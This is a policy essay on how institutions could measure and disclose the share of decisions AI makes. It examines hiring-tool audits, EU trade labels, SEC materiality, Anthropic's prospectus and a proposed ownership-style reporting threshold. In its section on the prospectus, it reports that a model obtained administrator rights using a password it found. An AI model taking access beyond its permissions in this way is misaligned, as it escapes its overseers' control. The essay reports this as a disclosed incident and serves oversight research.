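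Very few employers publish anything under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer that posts nothing on its website might use no such software, might have decided that its recruiters' involvement exempts it, or might be ignoring the law.

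*Auditing Work* (2024), by Lara Groves and colleagues, comes closer to an explanation. Its interviewees, who worked with the law as auditors and in other roles, said that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Weak enforcement probably also contributed. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

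This is good evidence that companies interpret a narrow test in their own favour, but not direct evidence that they hire people to click "approve". No study appears to have counted employers that did so. Courts have found some human review to be nominal. In a 2023 case about several Uber drivers dismissed for alleged fraud, Uber said that its staff had been involved, but an appeal court in Amsterdam found their part to be little more than symbolic.

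Better data may come from Europe, where the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that regulators will examine whether people really review the decisions. If the national authorities asked every employer how long recruiters spend on each candidate and how often they depart from the software's ranking, they would have the first figures on nominal review across many companies.

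### What these duties leave out

All these laws are designed to inform individuals, and their disclosures don't show what share of decisions AI makes or influences. An Australian lender's privacy policy might state that software helps set interest rates without giving the number of customers affected. In Colorado, a lender that used software to decide 10,000 applications and refused 2,000 would send 2,000 explanations of the software's role. The other 8,000 customers might see only a general notice on a website. Counting the explanations would give the number of refusals that AI influenced, but not the number of approvals. Lenders must keep records for three years to demonstrate compliance, so Colorado's attorney general might be able to reconstruct a fuller figure, but lenders don't have to calculate one themselves.

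Even a duty to list kinds of decision can produce very little disclosure. In October 2025, the OAIC checked 23 Australian government agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and were required to publish operational information under freedom of information law. Four disclosed that they used automation, two others were probably using it without saying so, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the remaining 17 used it. The new privacy duty is more specific and carries a penalty, though a very small one for a large bank. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* puts the maximum for failing to meet the transparency requirements at A$66,000.

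These laws cover only decisions about a particular person. Most of the laws apply if a bank refuses a customer's mortgage because of a score. But if the bank's AI system recommends that it stop offering mortgages in a whole region, and the board agrees, thousands of people lose access to credit and none of them receives a notice. The laws also don't apply when an AI system divides a ministry's budget among hospitals or drafts the regulation that sets the eligibility rules for a benefit. AI may affect the most people through decisions like these, and a company could comply with every law in the table without mentioning any of them.

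## What companies tell financial regulators and investors about decisions made by machines

A bank that stops offering mortgages in a region on the advice of an AI system may have to tell its shareholders, even if it doesn't have to tell the people affected. Financial rules produce two kinds of record about decisions made by machines. In European securities trading, firms record which person or program decided on each transaction. In reports to investors, managers mostly describe their use of AI in words, and only if they judge it important to investors.

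### A label on every trade

When an investment firm in the EU buys or sells a share or bond, it must report the transaction to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which has applied since January 2018, the firm must identify the person or "computer algorithm" that decided to buy or sell (Article 8) and, separately, who or what was responsible for carrying out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange (Article 9). Britain kept the rule when it left the EU, and Article 8 appears in the handbook of its markets regulator, the FCA, as *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*.

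Regulators use transaction reports mainly to investigate market abuse, and the labels in them identify the trader or program to look into. The labels also record, at the time of each decision, who or what made it. Government registers and AI companies' own figures lack such a record. A regulator could use the labels to calculate the share of decisions made by programs without asking firms for new data.

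A firm that reports how many of its decisions are made by machines would have to choose what to count. Suppose a fund manager decides to buy a million shares at $20 each, and a program carries out the order in 2,000 trades. On the same day, another program at the firm decides on and carries out 500 trades of $1,000 each.

| What is counted | Total | Attributed to a program | Program's share |
|---|---|---|---|
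| Transactions, by who decided | 2,500 | 500 | 20% |
| Transactions, by who carried them out | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |
| Money, by who decided | $20.5 million | $0.5 million | 2.4% |
| Separate decisions to invest | 501 | 500 | 99.8% |

A reader couldn't work out the last row from the labels alone, because the fund manager's single decision appears in 2,000 reports. The rule's best feature is probably that it separates the decision from its execution. Without that distinction, the firm could truthfully report that programs handle all its trading, which would hide that a person chose where nearly all the money went.

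The labels work less well when a person and a program decide together. If several people share an investment decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. If a person and a program both take part in carrying out a trade, the firm must pick one, using criteria set in advance. There is no label for a trader who accepts whatever the software suggests. The firm can name the trader, just as a firm could have named the data analysts in Anthropic's experiment, but the report then shows only who had formal authority.

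"Computer algorithm" covers much more than AI. A program that sells whenever a price drops by 5% counts, and so does a machine-learning system that reads the news. The algorithmic share could therefore be close to 100% at a firm that uses no AI in the modern sense. Because each firm assigns its own codes to its programs, two firms that rent the same model will report it under unrelated codes, so a regulator couldn't tell from the codes if much of the market was following one system.

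Article 8 applies only when a firm invests its own money or has a client's mandate to choose investments. If an app recommends a share and the customer taps "buy", the customer has made the decision under the rule, no matter how rarely customers reject the app's recommendations.

Other institutions could copy the method fairly cheaply where software already logs each case. An insurer could label every claim "officer", "program" or "program proposed, officer approved". It should test its officers with planted errors in cases of the last kind, because the label wouldn't show whether the officer had thought about the claim. The method suits decisions that are made in large numbers and recorded in a standard form. It is much harder to apply to a decision to enter a new market, which may emerge from a year of meetings. If other regulators kept their reports confidential, as the trading reports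 are, the public would learn little, because it would see only what the authorities chose to publish.

### What counts as material

Companies mostly decide what to include in their reports to investors, using the test of *materiality*. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main users, such as investors' decisions to buy, hold or sell. Under the US Supreme Court's test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, companies consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

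This test measures money at risk, which can be quite different from the share of decisions made by AI. If a bank's software decides 95% of credit card applications and makes about as many mistakes as the staff it replaced, an investor has little reason to care. But if another bank lets software make 1% of its trades, and those trades could wipe out a year's profit, the investor would want to know.

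The materiality test is badly suited to detecting gradual change across an industry, because each company applies it separately and from the investor's point of view. If every lender in a country hands another five percentage points of its loan decisions to software each year, no single year's change is likely to be material to investors in any one lender. After ten years, software decides half the loans. Even then, an investor choosing between these lenders might not care, because the change is common to all of them and gives no reason to prefer one. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this sort of shift.

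### The recommendation to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has an Investor Advisory Committee, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created to advise it. On 4 December 2025 the committee voted, "with some dissent" according to Free Writings' *Investor Advisory Committee*, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. It complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies currently tell investors, as Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025) lists what the draft would have companies do:

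- adopt a definition of artificial intelligence;
- disclose how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does;
- report how they are deploying AI and, if material, how this affects internal operations and consumers.

According to an excerpt in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee's draft would have added AI guidance to existing disclosure items instead of calling for a separate AI report. Those items cover the description of the business, legal proceedings, cybersecurity and management's discussion of results.

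None of this would require a company to report to what extent AI makes its decisions. Under the last item, which comes closest, a lender might report that using AI in loan approvals has cut its costs by 12% without saying whether anyone still reads the applications. The item on definitions might also improve consistency less than the committee hoped. If each company adopts its own definition, a bank that counts the scoring formulas it has used for decades will report a lot of AI, while a rival that counts only chatbots will report very little. Investors could still compare each bank's reports from year to year if it kept the same definition.

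The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rejected the idea at the same meeting, arguing that companies already have to report their use of AI if it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes him as believing that investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules". The recommendation doesn't bind the SEC, and The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) describes it as unlikely to lead to rules or guidance but useful to companies as a guide to good practice.

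Atkins has a point, since a special rule for every new technology would lengthen reports that are already long. But his argument depends on companies knowing when their use of AI has become material. A company can't judge that very well if it has never counted the decisions it delegates or tested how staff handle the software's proposals.

### The Partnership on AI's draft

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, a draft that the nonprofit published in July 2026, goes into much more detail. It is a guide to using existing reporting standards and adds no requirements. None of the main sustainability standards has a topic dedicated to AI, so companies must report on AI under other topics or add an AI topic themselves. The recommendations cover governance, strategy, the management of risks and effects, and metrics.

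The draft distinguishes *financial materiality*, which concerns investors, lenders and other creditors, from *impact materiality*, which concerns readers such as governments, academics and civil society organisations. These readers want to know how a company affects people, society and the environment, so impact materiality could cover software that refuses thousands of people a service even if the refusals barely affect profit.

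Still, the draft contains no direct request for the share of decisions that AI makes. It lists "human oversight and control" among the ways to reduce harm, but a company could cover this in one sentence. It also suggests that companies explain who has "ultimate authority" over AI, but they will normally name a committee or an executive, and so describe formal authority.

The closest figure to a measure of how many decisions AI makes is the percentage of revenue associated with high-risk uses of AI, such as employment decisions and access to essential services, but it is a poor substitute. A firm that earns 30% of its revenue from hiring software would report 30% whether its customers let the software reject people or only use it to sort files. A retailer that used the same software to screen 200,000 applicants for its own shops could report zero by arguing that screening brings in no revenue.

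Partnership on AI considers many effects of AI unsuited to numeric measurement and says that figures often become material only when combined with an explanation. That seems right for decision shares, which mean little without a definition of what counts. A company could in principle use the draft's open-ended section on metrics to report its decision share for one kind of decision, along with the definition and an override rate, though the draft includes no such suggestion.

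### Anthropic's registration statement

A company must file a registration statement before selling shares to the US public, and investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood, so it is a more serious commitment than a blog post. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, is unusual because it includes a warning to investors about the role of AI in the company's own research.

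Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's amended risk factors include a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and had concluded that no existing model met the definition.

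IT之家 also translates Anthropic's admission that it had failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research promptly, and might do so again. Anthropic was slow to notice even though it had far more data on its own use of AI than most companies will ever collect. The admission may be the most useful statement in the filing for anyone designing a disclosure rule, because a duty to report a change within days is of little use if the company discovers the change months later.

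The company told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. To keep people in charge of development, it was considering a policy change that would include human approval of some decisions, which it did not specify. This statement does not commit the company to making the change, and investors can't tell from it how much time the reviews would take.

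The filing is far more exact about which people control the company. According to its cover page, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a trust will generally elect a majority of the directors. The warnings about AI-driven research include no comparable figure for how much AI determines what the company does. This is partly because the definition of votes in securities law has developed over decades, while there is no agreed unit for measuring influence over a research programme.

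Anthropic amended its prospectus again on 10 November. 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the two versions and found that the company had replaced many uses of "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", after the president ordered federal agencies to use that term. The order didn't bind Anthropic, which explained that it uses the terms interchangeably. The change wouldn't mislead a careful reader, but a researcher who tracked disclosure by searching filings for "AI" would have recorded a drop. 梁 also reports a disclosure that a model had obtained administrator rights with a password it found. Investors can learn from such a disclosure what an agent did without permission, which they can't learn from general warnings about oversight.

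### Counting jobs

Another proposal, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would have large companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill in November 2025.

These figures would be useful for labour policy, but they are a poor measure of how many decisions AI makes. If 20 credit officers keep their jobs but start approving whatever the software proposes, the bank reports no job losses even though the software now decides nearly every loan. A company that replaces 200 typists with transcription software reports 200 job losses but has delegated hardly any decisions. Employers would also have to judge whether AI caused each layoff, and some would blame AI because it makes them look better than admitting that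 sales fell.

### Boilerplate and exaggeration

Much of what companies tell investors is standard text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first version of the filing, calls such documents mostly repetitious boilerplate but says some parts still count. Lawyers have good reason to include every imaginable risk, because a company is harder to sue over a problem it warned about. But a sentence such as "our AI systems may make errors" is true of every company that uses AI, so it doesn't help an investor distinguish between them. Disclosing an override rate would give investors information specific to the company.

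The figures companies disclose can also be false, and the SEC has pursued several companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had claimed its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with deceiving investors about the share of purchases its AI completed without people. They alleged that the true share was effectively zero.

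Both cases concerned something very close to the share of decisions made by AI, and in both the alleged lie exaggerated AI's role. A government agency might instead prefer to understate it. An auditor would therefore need to know whom the figure is meant to impress and have access to case-by-case records. If those records carried labels like the ones used in securities trading, the auditor could draw 200 orders at random and check who handled each one.

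### Investors and the public

Even accurate reports to investors may omit what other people most need to know. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public.

Shareholders and the public can want opposite things. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A shareholder who accepts this would want the company to delegate research to AI faster, whereas many members of the public would prefer it to slow down. A report written for shareholders could honestly present a rising AI share as good news.

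More ordinary businesses have the same conflict. Suppose a health insurer's software wrongly refuses 10,000 claims of $300 each, and 5% of the patients appeal and win. The insurer keeps $2.85 million, about 0.14% of a $2 billion annual profit. Unless a large lawsuit seems likely, the refusals are probably immaterial to investors, even though they matter a great deal to the 9,500 patients who weren't paid.

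European reporting standards deal with this better, because companies covered by them must consider impact materiality as well as financial materiality. Partnership on AI notes that the EU adopted revised standards in July 2026 that apply from the 2027 financial year. If the insurer concluded that its software's effect on patients was material and that no existing topic covered it adequately, it would have to report on that effect specifically. But the insurer itself makes that assessment, and it might never find the wrongful refusals unless enough patients appealed.

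## Whether a share-ownership disclosure rule could be applied to AI influence

The materiality test lets a company judge whether investors need to hear about its software, but US securities law sets a fixed *disclosure threshold* for large shareholders. Under the SEC's Regulation 13D-G, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a company's registered voting shares must file a public report, Schedule 13D, within five business days. The rule covers *beneficial owners*, meaning anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares, directly or through a contract or other arrangement. The owner must state the purpose of the purchase, including any plans for a merger or new directors. If the facts change materially, the owner must amend the report within two business days, and buying or selling 1% of the class always counts as a material change. Investors who aren't trying to influence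 control can usually file a shorter form, Schedule 13G.

A similar rule for AI would require a report once AI influence over an institution passed a set level. The amount and kind of influence that triggers the report would be the *reportable stake*.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) may contain the closest proposal so far. It would require financial firms to report which outside fraud-scoring vendors and shared data pools their AI agents depend on, and roughly how much of the agents' decision-making weight comes from those sources. Aldridge and Krawciw worry that many firms could make the same mistake at once, for example by wrongly declining the same customers after a shared vendor updates its model. The requirement would cover any such vendor, however small its share, so it has no equivalent of the 5% threshold for share ownership. A vendor's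 weight also differs from the share of decisions it changes. Its score might carry 20% of the weight in a fraud model and change none of a month's decisions, or change all the close ones.

### Translating the rule

A threshold for AI would need a counterpart for each part of the ownership rule. The right-hand column gives the most workable ones.

| Part of the rule | For shares | For AI |
|---|---|---|
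| Class | Voting shares of one kind | Decisions of one kind in a fixed period, such as personal loans in a quarter |
| Holder | Whoever can vote or sell the shares | The provider of the tool, and of the model it runs on |
| Filer | The holder | The deployer |
| Trigger | Acquiring more than 5% | AI's share passing a set level for any reason |
| Purpose | The holder's plans for the company | What the system may decide, who can change it, and any plans to reduce human review |
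| Amendment | A change of 1% | A larger or longer-lasting change |

A 5% share means something different for AI influence than for share ownership. A shareholder with 5% of the votes has a small influence on every matter put to a vote, whereas a tool that decides 5% of loans fully determines those decisions and has no influence on the rest.

Share ownership can also be measured at a single moment, but decisions happen over time, so the rule would need a period over which to count them. If a lender uses the last 90 days, and its software goes overnight from settling 4% of loans to settling 10%, the 90-day figure would take just over two weeks to pass 5%. A shorter period would reveal the change sooner but would be noisier. Noise would also affect the duty to amend at 1%. If a lender decides 1,000 loans a month and software settles each with a probability of 5%, the share will change by at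 least one percentage point from one month to the next about a third of the time through chance alone.

A model can't sign a report or answer for a false one, so the holder has to be a company. The deployer is one candidate, because it is answerable for the decisions. But according to SEC (2017), a set of staff answers that the agency last updated in November 2026, an investor who lets an adviser vote and sell all her shares still has to report them if she can take that authority back within 60 days. By the same reasoning, a lender that could switch off its software within 60 days would hold 100% of its own decisions, and a report of that figure would be useless.

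It makes more sense to treat the provider as the holder and have the deployer file the disclosure. A deployer, such as a lender, chose the tools and has the case records, while a provider may know how many files its software scored but not how many the lender decided in total. This reverses the arrangement for shares, where the company publishes the total and the shareholder uses it to work out her percentage.

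Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) considers a harder case, in which AI runs a company and no person controls it. It proposes counting anyone who benefits financially from the company as a beneficial owner, which would help the authorities find someone to hold liable. For an ordinary lender, though, this rule would identify the shareholders, who may not know how the lender's software treats applicants.

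The disclosure trigger can't depend on a purchase, because AI's share of decisions can rise without one. The ownership rule is already fairly strict about this. In the SEC staff's view, a customer whose broker mistakenly buys past 5% has to file even if she refuses to pay for the extra shares and tells the broker to sell them. A shareholder whose percentage rises only because the company has fewer shares outstanding must also report, though she may use the short form. Similarly, a lender's software might decide 48 of 1,000 loans one month and 48 of 900 the next, raising its share from 4.8% to 5.3% without any change in how the lender works.

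AI's share of decisions would also rise if loan officers gradually stopped reading files. The share-ownership rule's five-day deadline runs from the date of the trade. No invoice or contract marks when officers stopped reading, so the deadline for AI disclosure would have to run from when the lender had, or should have had, the figures.

Software has no plans of the kind that Schedule 13D requires shareholders to disclose, but the people who configure it may. Instead of stating a purpose, the lender would describe what the system may decide, what it optimises, and who can change the model or its instructions. The SEC staff's approach to vague statements would be worth copying. A shareholder who has only reserved the right to take a company private must amend her report once she forms a specific plan to do so, even if she hasn't yet approached management. Likewise, a lender that had written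 "we may expand automation" would have to amend its report once it decided to end human review of small loans.

The rule would also need some kind of short form. Esanu (2026) argues that Schedule 13D's detailed, repeated disclosures suit institutional investors badly because they hold large positions in most public companies. A lender with dozens of AI tools would have a similar problem. Shareholders' eligibility for the short form depends largely on whether they have the purpose or effect of influencing control, but software can sway a lender's officers without anyone intending it. A lender might instead qualify if the decisions are minor, or if its officers caught planted errors in recent tests.

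### What could count as a stake

At least five things could take the place of votes.

| Stake | Can an institution count it? | Can readers compare institutions? | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that no person reviewed | Yes, if software logs each case | Fairly well, within one kind of decision | Add someone who clicks "approve" |
| Recommendations adopted unchanged | Yes, if the log keeps both versions | Poorly, because some have easier cases | Make trivial changes |
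| Options removed before a person sees them | Only if a full list of options exists | Poorly, because lists differ in length and quality | Rank options last instead of removing them |
| Permission to spend or act | Yes, from access settings | Well for money, poorly for other actions | Split permissions among several agents |
| Decisions the institution couldn't make without the system | Only by switching the system off | Poorly, unless everyone runs the same test | Bring in extra staff for the test |

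Counting only decisions that no person reviewed is the simplest option, but it would have the same weakness as laws that exempt reviewed decisions. Counting all adopted recommendations would include those an officer approved without review, but also those an officer carefully checked and agreed with. This count would also be easy to evade. An officer could change the interest rate on a $10,000 loan from 7% to 7.01%, which would cost the customer about $1 a year, and the recommendation would count as altered instead of adopted.

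Counting the options an AI removes measures its control over the agenda, which the other stakes mostly miss. However, the percentage depends heavily on the denominator. A hiring tool that rejects 860 of 900 applicants has decided 96% of the applications but hasn't chosen who gets the job. If the tool instead ranks all 900 and the manager reads only the first 40, the measured stake is zero, even though the manager still never reads the other 860 applications.

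An institution can count the permissions its AI agents hold before they use them. Similarly, the ownership rule generally counts shares that a person has a right to acquire within 60 days. Aldridge and Krawciw propose two limits on what an agent may do alone, one on each action and one on the total over a period. If the limits were $500 per refund and $20,000 per day, an agent that issued 100 refunds of $400 in a day would stay within the first but exceed the second. The daily limit, as a percentage of the company's daily spending, could serve as the equivalent of an ownership stake. It wouldn't cover actions without a price, such as deleting a database.

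The last stake is the closest to what worries Kulveit and colleagues, because it concerns whether people could take decisions back. Suppose a lender switches off its software for a week in which 250 applications arrive, and its staff decide 150. The lender couldn't have decided the other 40% on time without the software. But the result depends on what else stops working. If switching off the software also disables the filing system, staff may decide nothing, and the lender will measure a dependence of 100% that includes its dependence on the filing system.

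The trigger and the contents of the report can use different stakes. The lender and its regulator should be able to count the trigger in the same way, which favours unreviewed decisions and permissions. To stop lenders from avoiding the trigger by having officers approve recommendations without checking them, the rule could treat an adopted recommendation as the software's decision unless the lender had test results showing that its officers check. Once a report is due, it could also cover removed options and the switch-off test, which need more explanation. Schedule 13D has a similar structure, since a percentage determines who files and much of the form is a written account of plans and contracts.

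### A lender with three vendors

Suppose a lender decides 1,000 loan applications a month using tools from three vendors, each for a different group of applications. All three tools run on the same *base model*, a general-purpose AI model that the vendors license from another company.

| Possible holder | Loans settled a month | Share | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor | 40 | 4% | No |
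| Second vendor | 40 | 4% | No |
| Third vendor | 30 | 3% | No |
| Provider of the base model | 110 | 11% | Yes |

If the rule looked only at vendors, the lender would report nothing, although one company's model settles more than a tenth of its loans.

The ownership rule catches some hidden concentrations by treating people as a *group* if they agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares. In the SEC staff's view, shareholders form a group and must add their holdings together if they jointly hire an adviser to talk a company out of a share offering. The three vendors have made no agreement and may not know that they share a customer, so a test based on agreement would miss them.

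A more useful precedent is the requirement that an owner add up all her shares of a class, however she owns them. If the rule treats the provider of the base model as the holder, the total is 11%. To calculate it, the lender must know which model each tool runs on, and vendors may want to keep that secret. Hedge funds have long argued similarly for hiding their clients' names. In July 2026 the SEC said that a fund set up to buy into one company and campaign for changes there must name its investors in its report (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026, *US activist investors must disclose clients in filings, SEC says*). Those investors knew which company their money would target, whereas a base-model provider often won't know which lenders use its model. Naming the provider would therefore show that lenders depend on it, without implying that it plans to influence them.

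The three percentages can be added to give a combined share of 11% only because no application goes through two tools. If the largest group included every application in the smaller groups, the combined share would be 4%. The lender should therefore count each affected application once instead of adding percentages.

Someone would also have to check that the base model actually decides these loans, since one vendor might use it only to read payslips and then apply its own income rule. The lender could rerun the 110 applications with another base model, much as Aldridge and Krawciw would have contracts let firms rerun a vendor's software with different inputs. If 22 outcomes changed, the choice of base model would have affected 2.2% of all the lender's decisions, which is below the threshold. However, this test would miss any influence from a fault that both models share, because they would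 give the same wrong answers.

A fixed threshold also encourages people to stay just below it. The lender could replace one tool that decides 6% of loans with two that decide 3% each, built on different base models. There is a parallel in company law, where Delaware's SB 21 replaced an open-ended test of who controls a company with ownership thresholds. *Influence Without Control* (2026) argues that this lets companies design control in advance, whereas courts used to determine it afterwards.

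Small shareholdings can also carry a lot of influence. *Disproportionate Influence* (Aggarwal and Eldar, 2026) describes hedge funds that press for major changes with less than 10% of the shares. Similarly, an AI tool that decides 3% of loan applications could matter more than one that decides 10%, if the 3% are for the largest mortgages.

One fix is to add a second test for influence that the percentage misses. Transparency International U.S.'s *U.S. Beneficial Ownership Directory Fact Sheet* (2021) describes a US law that identified a company's owners by a 25% stake or by "substantial control", partly because people can mask or manipulate their stakes. A second test creates uncertainty, since a lender couldn't be sure in advance whether it had to file. Delaware's courts have also differed widely in how they judge control. Laster's *How to Evaluate Non Majority Control Part II* (2026) reports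 that some decisions in the past two decades gave little weight to anything except voting power, and in practice only from about 35%, while others looked at who controlled what the company did.

### Influence has no fixed total

Holders' shares of the votes in a company add up to 100%, but shares of influence over decisions can exceed 100% in total. If a lender grants a loan only when it passes a fraud tool, a credit score and an affordability check, any of the three could have stopped every loan granted. One could attribute 100% of those loans to each, for a total of 300%.

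Reported shareholdings can overlap as well, which makes this problem less serious. Two people who share the power to vote the same shares are both beneficial owners of them, and Schedule 13D has separate boxes for sole and shared voting power. A lender could similarly report the loans that a tool settled alone separately from those where other tools could also have changed the result. This would double the number of figures, and some readers would add them up anyway.

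Another fix is to measure people's part in decisions, which does have limits, since the share of cases a person examined must be between 0% and 100%. The lender would have to report when that share, or the time officers spent on each case, had dropped by a set amount. This is milder than the minimum human participation that Moon and Boudreaux suggest, because the lender could let participation fall to any level if it reported the drop.

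The rule would need to compare each year with a fixed starting year. Suppose officers' time per case falls by 10% a year and a drop of half triggers disclosure. A comparison with the previous year would never trigger it, but a comparison with the first year would do so in the eighth, when officers would spend 48% of the original time on each case.

The main drawback of this repair is false alarms. A better form might halve the time a careful officer needs, and the lender would have to report that improvement as a loss. Managers might also keep officers on each case longer without giving them anything useful to do. According to CFO Dive, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would require quarterly reports on layoffs and changed roles due to AI, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Those reports would be an even rougher guide to AI influence, since they count jobs rather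 than decisions.

### Influence that nobody set out to buy

A hedge fund that builds up a stake knows what it is buying, but a base-model provider may not know how much influence it has over lenders. It gains that influence through its customers' sales, and each lender hands over decisions one task at a time, so the lenders may not know the total either. *Control Capture and Competition* (Sokol and Rhee, 2026) discusses a related gap in competition law. A company that makes a critical component for AI could gain control over a market through restrictive contracts, without the share purchase that would trigger a merger review.

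Shareholders sometimes report a stake late even when they can easily count it. Carter Ledyard's *Schedule 13D and 13G* (2026) describes the SEC's case over Elon Musk's purchases of Twitter shares in 2022. The SEC alleged in January 2025 that his trust had not disclosed on time that it owned more than 5% of the company's shares, and the case had settled by July 2026. Brokers keep dated records of every share purchase. It would be much harder to prove when a base model began to account for more than 5% of a lender's decisions, unless the lender had logged which model it used for each one. Aldridge and Krawciw would require such a log for every output, including the model's version.

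With those logs, a regulator could calculate totals for each provider. Suppose 50 lenders the size of the one above each let the same base model settle 4% of applications. None would file, but the model would settle 2,000 applications a month across them, and a single update to it could change decisions at all 50. Adding a threshold of 1,000 decisions a month for each provider would cover this case.

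Existing company reports can't supply the figures. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 21% of energy companies' annual reports for 2025 mentioned adopting AI, but only 9% mentioned an AI vendor. Among data infrastructure companies, 55% mentioned adopting AI and 25% mentioned a vendor. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread through banks' AI vendors, says supervisors need a report from each bank on which vendors it depends on, and a common list of the services vendors provide. Work on both is under way in the EU under DORA, its law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems.

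Compiling totals for each provider would be expensive, because every lender would have to report, including those far below 5%. An attacker could also use the resulting database to find which provider to compromise to reach the most lenders. The regulator could publish only the totals and keep each provider's customer list confidential, but it would still have to protect those lists.

### Where AI already does most of the work

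A lender whose software settles 92% of applications passed the 5% threshold long ago. If its competitors did too, a list of lenders above 5% would include all of them and wouldn't help readers tell them apart. Warnings about AI in annual reports have already lost some of their value because so many companies now include them. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

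It would help to have a series of reporting thresholds, and the ownership rule already has a few. Institutional investors must report faster above 10%, and some other passive investors can no longer use the short form once they reach 20%. For AI, the thresholds should get closer together towards the top, because a move from 90% to 95% halves the number of cases that people decide. A lender could report each time the human share halved, which would be when AI's share reached 50%, 75%, 87.5% and about 94%. With 1,000 applications a month, people would be deciding 500, 250, 125 and about 63 of them at those points.

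Each new threshold gives lenders another level to stay below and another figure to dispute. A lender whose share moved back and forth around 75% might also have to file every few weeks. The rule could require a report only if the share stayed above a threshold for two quarters, but then readers would learn of a real change half a year late.

### Threshold reports and periodic reports

Under any threshold, a lender that files nothing may be below the line, may have misread the rule, or may never have counted its AI decisions. Researchers studying New York City's law on hiring software could not tell such cases apart. Periodic reporting would require every lender to state its figure, even if it was zero, and a regulator could then check any reports of zero.

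US securities law uses both designs. Alongside the 5% rule, Section 13F requires quarterly reports from investment managers above a size threshold, which was $100 million in 2020. That year the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion, which would have exempted 90% of those managers, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Regulators would face the same pressure to raise a size threshold for AI reports.

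Requiring reports only from lenders above a threshold may not reduce the total work much, because every lender still has to count its decisions to find out whether it is above the threshold. Suppose there are 4,000 lenders, and each would need 30 hours a year to count decisions and another 10 to write a report. If all of them reported, the work would take 160,000 hours. If only the 400 lenders above the threshold reported, it would still take 124,000 hours, with 120,000 of those spent on counting.

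The clearest drawback of periodic reports is delay. If a lender had 45 days after the end of each quarter to report, as institutional investors often do with the short form, readers might not learn about a change made on 2 January until 15 May. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), which studies how AI makes investors behave alike, notes that quarterly filings can't capture what happens within a single day. It proposes adding more frequent monitoring of automated trading and a standard summary of each model that includes how often people override it.

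Specific events could trigger faster reports. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) draws on the rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents. For a lender, the events might be ending human review of one kind of loan, letting an agent spend above a set limit or changing the base model. The lender or a vendor makes each of these changes on a particular day, so the date would be far easier to establish than the day a moving average passed 5%. An annual report from every lender above a modest size, with prompt reports of these events, would probably work better than a copy of the ownership rule. If officers slowly stopped checking the AI's work, however, that would not show up until the next annual figures.

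Standard reports could increase the concentration that the rule is meant to reveal. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a paper on investment firms, warns that institutions' strategies will become more alike if regulators make them all use the same risk models or pass the same tests. Lenders might similarly all choose the one vendor whose software produces the required report automatically. Regulators could reduce this risk by standardising the figures and leaving lenders free to choose how they produce them.

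There is some evidence that publishing figures changes what companies do. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those gaps. Those figures measured failures, which few companies want to advertise. A lender, however, might present a high AI share to investors as a sign of efficiency. Publishing it next to the percentage of planted errors that officers missed would make that harder and give the lender a figure to improve.
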